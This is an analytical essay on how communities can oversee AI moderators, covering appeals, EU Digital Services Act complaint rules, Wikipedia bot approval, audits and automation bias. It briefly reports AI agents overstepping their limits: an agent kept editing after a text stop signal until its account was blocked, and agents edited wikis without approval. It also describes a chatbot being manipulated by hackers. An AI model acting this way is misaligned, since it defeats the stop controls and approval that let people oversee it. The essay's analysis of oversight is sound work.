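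The public constitution protects members from open changes to its text and from favours that the agent would have to justify under it. It does little against private instructions or a change of model unless members can verify which instructions and model the agent is using. A group that understands this and wants control will leave the constitution alone and change the instructions or the model instead. Communities that publish only the constitution may therefore feel safer than those without one, and watch the operator less closely than they should.

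A capture could be easier to undo if an agent governs the community, provided that someone with the necessary access wants to undo it. That person could restore the agent's old instructions within minutes and use its log to reverse wrongful blocks. Rebuilding the membership is harder. Many editors left Croatian Wikipedia because of the hostility, and one of its new administrators told the researchers in 2022 that fighting vandalism still left too little time to write the rules the edition needed.

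## How appeals work, and what they correct

Appeals are mostly futile in a captured community because the people who took it over hear them. Elsewhere, an appeal may be the only way for a member to get a mistake corrected without organising a protest. AI moderators will make appeals more important, since often nobody else will check what they remove.

Members can appeal a decision only if they know about it. Reddit's moderators can remove a comment without telling its author, who may never notice.

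### An appeal on a Discord server

Lee, Doan and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Community Appeals Systems*, interviewed 17 Discord moderators who handled appeals on servers with more than 1,000 members. Most of the appeals they described concerned bans or timeouts, which stop a member from posting for a while. An appeal typically goes through these steps:

1. A bot sends the member a private message with instructions for appealing. Some people never read it, and others give up on the server.
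2. The member fills in a form or contacts the moderators. Eleven of the 17 moderators mainly used a separate "appeals server", where a banned member can talk to them. Nearly all the forms ask why the moderators penalised the member and why they should accept the appeal. Many also ask what the member will do differently.
3. On some servers, the member first has to wait. Moderators there reject appeals that arrive within a set period, such as two weeks.
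4. Moderators collect the offending messages, the conversation around them and the member's history, mostly from logs that bots keep.
5. The moderators usually discuss the case as a group. Some teams vote, and on almost all servers an administrator decides if they cannot agree. Some teams exclude the moderator who imposed the penalty and anyone who knows the member personally.
6. The moderators tell the member the result, often with reasons if they reject the appeal. Some keep an eye on readmitted members for a while.

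Companies mostly use appeals to correct mistakes, but these moderators used them mainly to decide whether a rule-breaker deserved another chance. They looked for remorse, and several treated a long appeal as a sign of effort. One described a banned member who came back through an appeal and later joined the moderation team.

This procedure suits innocent people much less well than guilty people who have changed, because innocent people are likely to appeal at once and have nothing to apologise for. One moderator said, "People who appeal right afterward never get approved, essentially." Another would not enforce a waiting period strictly, because a colleague might have banned somebody in retaliation. Lee and colleagues spoke only to moderators and did not count outcomes, so it is unclear how often innocent members lose their appeals.

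An AI moderator would be good at collecting the evidence, which takes volunteers a lot of time. It would be a poor judge of remorse, because a member can have a chatbot write a long, thoughtful apology in seconds. The moderators said they could easily spot AI-written appeals, but they would not know about any they had missed.

Communities that use an AI moderator should probably separate two kinds of appeal. A member who says the decision was wrong should not have to wait or apologise. A waiting period makes sense only for members who accept that they broke a rule and want to return.

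### What a five-minute form changed

Moderators can spend an hour on an appeal that took its author ten seconds to write. In *AppealMod*, Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) tried to correct this imbalance in r/pics, a Reddit community with more than 29 million members. From April to August 2022, they randomly split 880 people who appealed bans into two groups. Half sent their message straight to the moderators, as usual. The other half first received a form from a bot, with three open questions and a task that involved telling permitted comments from prohibited ones. Moderators saw an appeal from this group only if the person completed the form, which typically took just under five minutes.

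| | Usual procedure | With the form |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals the moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals the moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Toxic appeals the moderators saw | 58 | 5 |
| Appeals the moderators granted | 48 | 42 |

The form hid 70 percent of appeals from the moderators, who still granted nearly as many. They also answered a larger share of the appeals they saw, 80 percent compared with 60 percent. Afterwards the team asked to use the system for every ban appeal.

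People who wrote toxic appeals were more likely to drop out. Of the 57 people whose appeals a program rated as toxic, 52 never finished the form, compared with 259 of the 385 others. Most of the people who dropped out had therefore not been rated as toxic. Atreja and colleagues conclude that the people who gave up were either toxic or insincere. Their evidence for insincerity comes from a classifier trained on 6,543 earlier appeals to predict which ones moderators would grant. A person whose predicted chance of success was 10 percentage points higher had 40 percent higher odds of finishing the form.

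The classifier measures how closely an appeal resembles past successful appeals, not how sincere it is. The researchers acknowledge that someone with a good case but poor English could score badly and also struggle with the form.

The similar number of successful appeals also doesn't rule out a large drop. There were six fewer with the form, a difference that could easily be chance, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 11 more to about 24 fewer, and 24 is half the number that succeeded without the form. The experiment also can't show how many wrongful bans the form left in place, because moderators granted some appeals to people who had deserved their bans but now seemed to understand the rules.

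The experiment ended three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A form that took five minutes in 2022 now takes a few seconds if a chatbot fills it in. The form would still put off people who write a quick insult and leave, but it would be much less effective at separating sincere appeals from insincere ones.

### What people want from an appeal

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, a 2020 experiment by Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, found that none of the appeal designs it tested improved perceived fairness. According to Atreja and colleagues' summary, participants who could write an explanation used it to defend what they had posted, add context or question the policy itself. Many asked for a person to review the decision.

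The participants responded to imaginary cases, and nothing they wrote could change the outcome, so the experiment measured what it is like to lose an appeal. Losing is common (about 90 percent of the r/pics appeals failed), and the lack of any effect on fairness is evidence against the idea that being heard consoles people who lose. The experiment does not show how people feel about a procedure they have seen reverse a mistake.

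Many people never appeal. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users, of whom 230 had appealed a decision and 245 had chosen not to. Some of those who had not appealed did not know how, and others expected no reply. The share who appeal is probably much lower among ordinary users, because people with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey, and most removals concern a single post that its author may not care much about.

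### How many errors appeals correct

A short formula shows what this means for mistakes:

wrongful removals left standing = N × e × (1 − a × r)

Suppose an AI moderator removes 10,000 posts (N) and 5 percent of the removals are wrong (e), which makes 500 errors. If members appeal 10 percent of those errors (a) and win 60 percent of the appeals (r), they appeal 50 and win 30, leaving 470 errors uncorrected.

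These numbers are only an illustration, but they make it possible to compare improvements.

| Change | Errors left standing |
|---|---|
| None | 470 |
| Reviewers recognise every error that members appeal | 450 |
| Members appeal half of the errors | 350 |
| The AI moderator makes half as many errors | 235 |

Even a perfect reviewer would correct only 50 errors, because nobody appeals the other 450. A community that wants fewer wrongful removals should therefore first improve the moderator's accuracy, then make sure members know about removals and can appeal easily. Better reviewers would help least while so few people appeal.

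The formula assumes that each successful appeal corrects one error. An AI moderator's operator could correct more by using the log to find and reverse similar mistakes. Suppose the 500 errors consist of 25 kinds of mistake, with 20 posts of each kind. If each affected member has a 10 percent chance of appealing, each kind of mistake has an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of being appealed at least once. If the reviewer recognises 60 percent of the kinds that are appealed, and the operator then restores every similar post, about 236 errors remain.

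That is half as many as before, without any more appeals. The reduction depends on somebody treating a successful appeal as evidence about other cases, which a busy moderator who restores one post and moves on will not do. Mistakes that nobody appeals would remain, and only random audits would find them.

### Meta's closed accounts

People are more likely to appeal when they lose an account than when they lose a comment, so appeals should correct a larger share of wrongful bans than of wrongful comment removals. In 2026 many Facebook and Instagram users appealed without success. In March Meta, which owns both platforms, said it would give AI more power to judge which accounts break its rules and to handle appeals. It later laid off thousands of employees, including some who had done this work, Constantin reported, drawing on a New York Times investigation.

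One of the users was Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business and had nearly a million followers. Meta flagged her accounts for deletion that month for alleged fraud. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation in New York, lost her accounts for alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent identity documents, complained to a government agency and wrote to Meta's employees, but got the accounts back only after the Times intervened.

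In September a woman in Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile and two Instagram accounts. She appealed, and within minutes Meta closed the case without telling her which rule her Facebook account had broken. She could reach only chatbots, according to Canadian news reports that SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) summarises. By then, more than 60,000 people had signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have a person review appeals.

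Wallace (2026) reported in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* that Meta blamed its own systems for restricting three political accounts that autumn, including those of the Brazilian president's campaign and an American protest coalition.

Meta told the Times that its new tools make 13 percent fewer mistakes than its employees and catch 10 percent more violations. It also said that older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. Both points may be true, but they concern the original bans and do not explain why the appeals failed to correct them.

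Suppose employees would make 500 wrongful bans and the AI makes 435, or 13 percent fewer, but the AI's appeals procedure never reverses any. By the formula, users would be better off with the employees if appeals under the employees corrected more than 13 percent of errors. If those appeals corrected 6 percent, as in the earlier example, 470 wrongful bans would remain, more than under the AI. If 60 percent of wrongly banned people appealed and 60 percent of them won, only 320 would remain.

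Meta's automated appeals presumably reverse some bans, so the real difference is smaller. Still, a more accurate moderator can make up for weak appeals when the penalty is removing a comment, but probably not when it is banning an account.

Meta's Oversight Board, a panel the company funds to review selected decisions independently, has also criticised the bans. In June 2026 it said it had "due process concerns" about how Meta handles them (Bell, 2026, *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*).

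### The Digital Services Act

Article 20 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to offer users a free internal complaints procedure and forbids them to decide complaints solely by automated means. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026), a written question from January, asks how the European Commission enforces this ban. The question is reasonable because an employee who approves hundreds of a model's recommendations a day might satisfy the wording without really reviewing anything.

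If the complaint fails, Article 21 lets the user take it to an outside body that a national regulator has certified. There were eleven such bodies in September 2026, according to *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026). They are free for users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. Platforms must cooperate in good faith but don't have to follow the decisions.

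Portugal is in the EU, so Hanson could have gone to one of these bodies even though Meta said she could not request another review. If no person took part in refusing her appeal, the refusal would seem to break Article 20.

But an outside body might not have helped her much. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers a body in Dublin that hears disputes about Facebook, Instagram and several other platforms. From April 2025 to March 2026, it received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts. It was able to review fewer than 150 of them in that time, because the platforms rarely sent the content that had led to the suspension. When a platform doesn't send the content, the body issues a default decision for the user, which the platform can ignore. Decisions, including default ones, took 65 days on average.

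In November 2026 the European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* concluded that the system works but needs clearer law and better cooperation between platforms and dispute bodies. It examined five problem areas, including whether platforms carry out the bodies' decisions.

Sullivan and colleagues object mainly to the fees. The idea for Article 21 came partly from a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, in which an outside dispute procedure made platforms' decisions more accurate. Users in the experiment paid a fee, which was refunded if they won, and the decisions were binding. The final law made the decisions non-binding and the fee optional, and competition between the dispute bodies then drove the fee to zero. Hungary's body, the last to charge users, dropped its fee of about €10 in March 2026.

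Sullivan and colleagues argue that free disputes encourage quantity over quality. The argument is sound in principle, although they have worked closely with the platforms, which would save money if fewer people complained. A refundable fee should discourage hopeless cases much as the r/pics form did, and a chatbot can't lower the fee. The fee would also discourage people who are poor or who expect to lose for reasons unrelated to the merits of their case.

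### Which communities the law leaves out

Article 19 exempts companies from both procedures if they have fewer than 50 employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, unless the Commission has designated their platform as very large. A volunteer who runs a small Mastodon server would therefore not have to offer either procedure, even if the law covers hobby servers.

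The exemption does not cover Reddit, which in August 2026 became a "very large online platform", a category with stricter duties (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). However, Article 20 applies to decisions by the platform's provider. When a volunteer removes a post under a subreddit's own rule, the decision is arguably the volunteer's, so the member may have no right to complain to Reddit about it.

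The law is less clear if Rules Hub removes the post, because the moderators chose the rule but the company's model applied it. A court could reasonably decide that the company removed the post. Communities that hand enforcement to the platform's AI might then give their European members a legal right of appeal that they never had against volunteer moderators. A community that runs its own agent on a small server of its own would not give its members this right.

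These rules could change. On 4 December 2026 the Commission asked for evidence to evaluate the whole law, including its rules on internal complaints and outside disputes. It aims to finish by November 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The Digital Services Act has produced far more data about appeals than any community has. The European Commission publishes totals for internal complaints and for disputes taken to outside bodies. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. The most recent figures for a single outside body come from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026).

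| Who reviewed the decisions | Period | Cases | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms | Since the law began to apply | 165 million | 30% |
| The largest platforms | July to December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39% |
| Outside bodies | January to June 2025 | More than 1,800 | 52% |
| Appeals Centre Europe | April 2025 to March 2026 | 2,907 after seeing the content | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe | October 2025 to September 2026 | 43,000 received, of which it reviewed only some | About 75% |

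People choose which decisions to appeal, and they are more likely to appeal when they think they can win. The share of appeals that succeed therefore depends on who appeals as well as on how many errors platforms make. A success rate of 30 or 75 percent doesn't mean that platforms get that share of all their decisions wrong.

In the earlier example, 5 percent of 10,000 removals were wrong, and members appealed 50 of those errors and won 30 times. Some of the 9,500 people whose posts were correctly removed will also appeal, and we assume they always lose.

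| Appeals against correct removals | All appeals | Overturned | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| 50 | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 450 | 500 | 30 | 6% |

The error rate is 5 percent in every row, yet a community could lower its overturn rate from 50 to 6 percent just by making it easier to appeal. Adopting a form like AppealMod's could raise the overturn rate.

The mix of cases also affects the rate. Appeals Centre Europe's rate rose from 59 percent to about 75 percent between its two reports, which overlap by six months. In the earlier period, it reviewed only 45 disputes about scams that platforms had left online. In the later one, it reviewed more than 1,000 and found that 86 percent of the posts broke the rules, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). Platforms may have become worse at catching scams, but a surge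 in reports of obvious scams would raise the overall rate even if the platforms had not changed.

Counting default decisions could make an overturn rate almost meaningless. In the year to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe decided 7,378 cases for the user by default, without seeing the content. It reports these cases separately, but if it included them, its overturn rate would be 88 percent. For suspended accounts, where it saw the content least often, it overturned only about 35 percent of the cases it could review.

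A low overturn rate can also mean that the reviewers miss mistakes. If an AI moderator hears appeals against its own decisions and always upholds them, the rate is zero. The Oversight Board's rate would be hard to interpret for another reason, because the Board chooses which cases to hear. Overturn rates are still useful for comparing similar appeals heard by the same reviewers. If the overturn rate for a community's "no self-promotion" rule doubles after a model update while the number of appeals stays the same, somebody should check how the new model applies the rule.

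### Who should hear the appeal

Communities with an AI moderator could choose among several kinds of reviewer. The evidence about them is mostly indirect, so the table is based largely on judgment.

| Reviewer | Main advantage | Main weakness | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | Answers at once and can use new facts from the member | Tends to repeat its own misreading | Removals where a fact was missing |
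| Another model | Avoids some of the first model's mistakes | May share others, and may not know local customs | Screening large numbers of appeals |
| A moderator | Knows the customs and can ask about them | Has little time, and may defend the team's prompt | Bans and disputes about intent |
| A jury of members | Applies the members' own standards | Slow, and may favour popular people | Disputes about how strict a rule should be |
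| An outside body | Does not depend on the people who run the community | Knows the community least | Suspected abuse by moderators or the operator |

People's opinions give only limited guidance on who should hear appeals, and they don't show which reviewer corrects the most mistakes. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) reviews research which found that people consider an appeal less fair when the original decision-maker hears it. But Yurrita and colleagues' loan experiment found no clear difference in procedural fairness, and Pan and colleagues' participants did not favour a jury.

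The best argument for AI review is that many appeals to volunteer moderators get no answer. Under the usual procedure in r/pics, the moderators did not respond to 175 of 438 people. A model would respond to all of them within seconds, at any hour. One Discord moderator also said that colleagues often dislike going back on their decisions, a reluctance that a model would not have.

An appeal to the same model also lets the member add information. In the bicycle subreddit, the woman whose post about her gear calculator was removed could explain that the calculator is free and answers the question in the thread. If the model had interpreted "self-promotion" too broadly because it lacked this information, it could correct the mistake immediately.

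Relying on new information from members also makes AI review vulnerable, because the model often can't check what they say and a dishonest member can try many stories until one works. In May 2026, hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts, according to Constantin. A support chatbot differs from an appeals reviewer, but both have to respond to strangers' requests about accounts, and a method that works once can work thousands of times.

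If the model interprets the rule wrongly, more facts may not help. A model that treats every link to a member's own work as promotion will reject the calculator again and give a more detailed explanation. The member has then used up the appeal, and the log contains two decisions that agree, which makes the mistake look better supported than it is. Using a different model for the appeal reduces this risk by an unknown amount, since models from different companies may have been trained on much of the same text.

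One compromise is to let a model grant appeals against removals but not refuse them. If it wrongly restores a post, members can see the post and report it again. Appeals it would refuse go to a moderator. Members would no longer lose an appeal because the model repeated the misreading that got their post removed, and those with obvious cases would get a quick answer. Dishonest members would exploit this, so the community would need to limit how many appeals the model can grant to one account over a given period. A person should decide all ban appeals, because a harasser who talks a model into lifting a ban can do a lot of damage before anyone notices.

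Few communities ban so many people that volunteers couldn't read every ban appeal, especially if an AI moderator has already taken over most of the removals. The usual objection, that people can't review so many appeals, may hold for Meta but is much less convincing for communities. People banned from r/pics in the last nine months of 2021 sent about 24 appeals a day, and during the 2022 experiment the moderators received about 7 a day. r/pics was one of Reddit's largest communities, and its moderators could share the work. Most subreddits would get far fewer ban appeals. There would be more appeals against removals, so a large community may need a model to sort those.

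## Who approves, checks and removes an AI moderator

Appeals correct only the decisions that members challenge. Somebody also has to decide whether an AI moderator should have its powers, look for mistakes nobody appeals, and remove those powers if it does badly. English Wikipedia has the longest experience of this, having allowed bots since 2002 on condition that people approve and supervise them.

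### How Wikipedia approves a bot

A bot can edit far faster than a person, people look less closely at each of its edits, and a malfunction can do a lot of damage. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, as it stood in May 2024, an operator therefore needs approval for every task that involves editing or other logged actions. An application usually goes through these steps:

1. The operator, who should be an experienced editor in good standing, describes exactly what the bot will do and shows that other editors want it done.
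2. Anyone can comment or ask questions.
3. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, which consists of volunteers with programming experience, authorises a short trial. The bot runs slowly enough for people to review its edits, and the operator repairs any mistakes.
4. The group approves or declines the task. If it approves, a bureaucrat marks the account as a bot.

The bot needs its own account, with a name that shows it is a bot and a page that identifies the operator. The operator has to answer questions promptly and repair any damage. Small fixes to the program don't require new approval, but a new task usually does. An editor known as Headbomb compared approval to a driving licence, which doesn't entitle anyone to drive at 200 km/h in a 50 km/h zone.

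Many bots have a stop button that other editors can press, and any administrator can block a bot that goes beyond its approval. Editors can also ask for a public re-examination of the approval. The operator of an ordinary bot doesn't automatically have to stop it when someone complains.

The conditions are stricter for bots with administrator powers, which can delete pages or block people. The operator must already be an administrator. Editors have to agree to the task in a widely read forum before the technical review, and any administrator can ask to see the code. The operator has to shut the bot down at the first sign of incorrect behaviour. If the operator loses the administrator position over misconduct, the bot loses its administrator powers at the same time.

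### What approval misses

Wikipedia's bot policy describes procedures but gives no count of failures, so it's hard to say how much harm those procedures have prevented. They have at least allowed editors who are otherwise suspicious of automation to accept bots with real power, such as ClueBot NG.

The approvals group has had its own problems with legitimacy. The Signpost's *BAG, CU nominations* (2008) reported that an editor proposed deleting the group in May 2007, complaining of a "rather massive bureaucracy". The group survived, and for a trial period anyone with relevant experience could join. The trial ended in February 2008, after a self-nominated member hurriedly approved a bot that did not follow the policy. Candidates for the group now face a week of public discussion.

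A short trial also can't detect slow effects. Halfaker and colleagues linked the decline in Wikipedia's active editors partly to programs that made it quicker to reject newcomers' edits. Each rejection might have looked reasonable in a trial.

The policy bars unsupervised bots from making edits that depend on context, even spelling corrections, and most of an AI moderator's work would depend on context. However, editors can make an exception by agreeing on an acceptable rate of false positives, as they have for bots that undo vandalism. A community could likewise decide how many wrongful removals it will tolerate from an AI moderator and then measure how many it makes.

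A vendor's update can change an AI moderator's judgment without any action by the operator, so operators would be safest treating a new model as a new bot and repeating the trial.

Some of the rules also assume that bots edit quickly. TomWikiAssist edited at a human pace, and editors disagreed about whether the rule on "bot-like editing" covered it, according to The Wikipedian. A text string that stopped the agent the first time failed the second time, but blocking its account worked. A reliable stop control should therefore act on the agent's permissions, which its operator cannot change.

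Approval only restrains people who apply for it. The agents that the Wikimedia Foundation attributed to OpenAI edited its wikis without applying. They also sent so much automated traffic that it may have contributed to a partial outage in May, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). Participants at the chat network Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* reaffirmed that the network should ban any agent software that could "wander", because agents had already caused trouble for the people running them. A ban is easier to understand than an approval procedure, but it doesn't help a community that wants an agent.

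### Public logs and second reviews

Once an agent is running, members need to know what it does. Communities can publish the moderation log, as most of the subreddits that Li and colleagues studied already did. But those communities strongly opposed censorship, so their moderators might have behaved well without a public log.

A public log helps only if someone with the power to act reads it. On Croatian Wikipedia, anyone could see a record of every edit, yet a small group controlled the edition for about a decade. Publishing removed posts can also expose private information or spread abuse, so some log entries have to omit the post's text.

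For an AI moderator, the log should also include the full instructions and the name of the model, since private instructions make capture easier. Members would still have to trust the operator to publish the instructions the model actually uses.

Slashdot, a technology news site, had readers review moderators' decisions. Its software gave randomly chosen regular readers a few points to raise or lower the scores of comments. It then showed samples of these ratings to other readers, who marked them as fair or unfair. People whose ratings often seemed unfair got fewer chances to moderate. This review, called meta-moderation, took each reader only a few minutes.

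The stakes were low, because a bad rating only made a comment less visible. The penalty also wouldn't work on a single AI moderator, since the community would have no better moderator to give its turns to. But the community can use the same method to find out which rules the agent applies badly, and then stop letting it enforce them.

### Elections, recall and overriding votes

Elections suit the operator better than the agent. Members can judge a person by their record in the community, but the same model can behave very differently under different instructions. Electing and dismissing the operator also gives members some control over those instructions.

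Being able to dismiss officials seems to matter more than being able to choose them. Croatian Wikipedia had no written procedure for removing administrators, while Serbian Wikipedia did, though the two editions differed in too many other ways for this to be strong evidence. Elections alone offer little protection against an organised group, as the campaigns on Chinese Wikipedia showed.

Members could also overrule an agent by direct vote, which is one of the rigid checks Schneider would allow. Conventional software should count the votes and carry out the result. If the agent decides who may vote or whether the motion is valid, members need its permission to overrule it.

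A vote achieves little if nobody carries it out. At Social.coop, a Mastodon server that its members govern democratically, the technical team is supposed to implement their decisions, but Schneider says it sometimes does so very slowly or not at all. The team consists of volunteers with small stipends, so the cause may be lack of time more than disregard for the vote.

PolicyKit, a research system from 2020, lets members write their procedures as short programs that run on the platform. A program might, for example, hold a vote on a moderator and remove them if two-thirds of voters agree. Schneider and his collaborators proposed modular politics, a design that would give members ready-made parts so they don't have to write programs. Decidim, which cities use to consult residents, and Aragon, which runs votes for blockchain-based organisations, roughly follow this model.

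Decidim depends on governments being willing to share power, which Schneider calls rare, and organisations using Aragon have often suffered from hacking and manipulation. A language model can now write the necessary code from a description, which makes these systems easier to set up but not necessarily to understand. A community might do best with just two fixed procedures, one for stopping the agent and one for replacing its operator.

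### What server operators would allow

The people who would install an AI moderator have their own views on what its limits should be. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues interviewed 20 administrators and moderators of independent servers, mostly on Mastodon, for *Attitudes, Imagined Roles, and Governance Boundaries for AI in Decentralized Social Media* (2026). The researchers showed participants sketches of possible features and two invented scenarios. In one, an AI removed a post by a long-standing member after several minor violations.

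Zhang and colleagues' interviews are more mixed than their conclusion that operators reject AI as an autonomous actor. One participant wanted a person to check "even the most obvious things", but another would let software delete spam accounts that showed several warning signs at once, and a third supported automatic action against threats and racial slurs.

They agreed more about irreversible actions, which many thought only people should take. The main exception was child sexual abuse material. One administrator, whose server already deletes suspected images automatically, would accept some false positives because a report might otherwise wait ten hours. Another wanted even these deletions to be reversible. Immediately hiding the image from everyone and keeping a secured copy would satisfy both, and might also help moderators follow US rules that require them to preserve and report such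 material.

Many participants would start an AI with no power to act and give it more only after it had proved reliable. They expected administrators to answer for its mistakes, apologise and restore what it had removed. They also thought members should be told about the AI in advance. One wanted a vote, followed by time for opponents to move to another server.

The interviews record the opinions of operators, not ordinary members, about hypothetical software. Nine of the 20 operators worked with servers for LGBTQ+ people, who have particular reason to distrust automated moderation. The interviews are better evidence of which software such operators would install than of which software would work.

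"Reversible" also needs a careful definition, because undoing a decision may not undo its effects. An administrator can restore a comment with one click, but if the conversation ended two days ago, nobody will read it. Similarly, lifting a ban doesn't let someone take part in a moderator election they missed while banned.

### People tend to agree with the machine

Most proposals for supervising AI rely on people to notice its mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to assume a machine is right and pay too little attention to contrary information, makes this difficult. So does confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

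*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people could check a language model on subjects they knew little about. Each of 192 participants answered four difficult questions, two on law, one on medicine and one on the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They knew the model was usually but not always right. They could question it for as long as they liked, and typically spent about seven minutes on each question.

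On their own, participants were right 55 percent of the time, little better than guessing. After talking to the model, they were right 71 percent of the time. The model alone scored 75 percent, so participants would have done slightly better by accepting all its answers.

Participants missed most of the model's errors and also rejected some of its correct answers, which the averages don't show. The researchers chose each participant's four questions so that the model got one wrong. Participants reached the right answer in 72 of those 192 cases, or 38 percent, and in 20 of the 72 the model had changed its answer during the conversation. When the model was right, the reported averages imply that participants were right about 82 percent of the time.

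Telling some participants about a possible bonus made no significant difference. Showing participants the model's arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong but didn't improve accuracy overall. In a second study, people became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but better models won't necessarily make checking easier, because their mistakes may be harder to notice. The unfamiliar topics are a bigger problem for applying the result to communities, because moderators know things the model may not, such as that promotion is allowed on Fridays. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier and more encouraging experiment, they found that people had probably helped most when they knew something the model did not. A review of 106 experiments that they cite similarly found that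 combining people with AI tended to improve results when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better.

A community should therefore have people check what they know best, such as its customs and the history between two members. It would be safer to hide the AI's decision until reviewers have made their final one than just to ask for their opinion first. Participants in the experiment recorded a guess before they talked to the model and still tended to move towards its answer.

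### AI reviewers raise false alarms

A second model could check every decision without getting tired. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models as overseers. The models checked restaurant recommendations against several requirements, such as price and service. Some recommendations were correct, and the others broke exactly one requirement. The evidence always included the reviews that revealed the error.

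The researchers also varied the account that came with each recommendation. Some recommendations had none, while others had a long description of how the assistant had supposedly checked every requirement. The overseers rejected at least 99 percent of the faulty recommendations regardless of the account.

Instead, they rejected more of the correct ones. When the evidence did not show which restaurant each review was about, the average false-alarm rate rose from 39 percent without an account to 60 percent with a detailed one. Naming the restaurant helped considerably, but false alarms still rose in three of the models.

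| Overseer | Restaurant not named: no account | Restaurant not named: most elaborate account | Restaurant named: no account | Restaurant named: most elaborate account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

The two Claude models in the study did better. Their false-alarm rates rose from 22 to 30 percent for one and from 26 to 37 percent for the other without restaurant names, and hardly changed with names. Qwen was almost equally confident whether it was right or wrong, so discarding its less confident objections would not have helped.

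False alarms matter a great deal when most decisions are correct. Suppose an AI moderator makes 1,000 removals, 50 of them wrong, and a second model flags all 50. If the second model has a false-alarm rate of 39 percent, it also flags about 370 correct removals, so volunteers receive about 420 cases to review. At a rate of 60 percent, they receive 620.

The rates in moderation may be quite different, since the study used only 19 restaurant tasks. The near-perfect detection is even less likely to carry over, because a model that doesn't know a community's custom can't find it in the evidence, and a second model may not know it either. Still, the results suggest giving an AI reviewer the post, the rule and a conversation that shows who wrote what, but not the first model's account of its reasoning. Before relying on the reviewer, a community should test it on removals that people have already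 found correct.

### How many decisions to audit

In a random audit, people review decisions that a computer has picked by chance. A fairly small sample is enough to estimate an error rate. If the true rate is p and the sample contains n decisions, the 95 percent margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If the true error rate is 5 percent and the audit reviews 400 randomly chosen decisions, the 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400), or about 2 percentage points. The audit would usually give a result between 3 and 7 percent. The margin is almost the same whether the agent has made 10,000 decisions or a million. Halving the margin takes four times as many reviews.

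The computer should draw the sample from removed comments, not from all comments. In the earlier example, the AI moderator removed 38 of the community's 1,000 comments a day, so a sample of 400 from all comments would contain only about 15 removals.

The overall rate can also hide mistakes that affect a small group. If 40 of the 400 removals are of posts by newcomers, the margin of error for newcomers is almost 7 points. A community that worries about newcomers has to sample more of their removed posts. The sample can also miss rare mistakes entirely, since a misreading that causes 1 removal in 500 has only a 55 percent chance of appearing in it.

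Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose 5 percent of removals are wrong and each reviewer misjudges 10 percent of cases. A single reviewer would report an error rate of about 14 percent, mostly by objecting to correct removals. If a removal counts as wrong only when two reviewers independently say so, the reported rate falls to 5 percent. Real reviewers share some opinions and so will make some of the same mistakes, which makes the correction less accurate. In disputes about how rude is too rude, the audit measures only how often the reviewers disagree with the moderator.

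Finally, if reviewers know that the sample contains only posts the AI removed, they know its decision on every post. Mixing in posts that members reported but the AI left up would hide the AI's decisions and also show whether it is too lenient.

### Which agents can a community govern?

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose a more ambitious system, in which an agent can run only while its community keeps paying for it. Members receive a currency that they can use only for governance. In each period they spend some of it to authorise the agent or to halt it. If the contributions on one side are c₁, c₂ and so on, that side's strength is

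(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

This formula favours broad support over wealth. Five supporters who spend 4 units each, or 20 in total, have a strength of (5 × √4)² = 100, while a single opponent who spends 36 has a strength of only 36. To win, supporters must also reach a minimum strength and beat the opposition by a set margin, which can be larger for starting an agent than for keeping it. The agent then receives a limited amount of computing power under a licence that expires.

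The system suits agents with a definable community, effects that people can reverse, both supporters and opponents, and work that grows with computing power. Somebody must also be able to verify the results. Chandra and colleagues rate community moderation only "Medium". It meets most of the criteria, but computing power is only partly useful as a control, and nobody can clearly establish whether moderation has done harm.

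Even "Medium" may be too high. The system assumes that every participant is a verified, separate person, which few online communities can check. This assumption is crucial because, under the formula, a person who spends 36 units has a strength of 36 but could raise it to 1,296 by spending 1 unit from each of 36 accounts.

Limiting computing power is also a poor way to control a moderator, because the agent would read fewer posts but judge them no better. And the formula gives little protection to a minority. If 1,000 satisfied members spend 1 unit each, their strength is 1 million. Fifty members whose dialect the model keeps misreading would reach only 22,500, even if they spent 9 units each.

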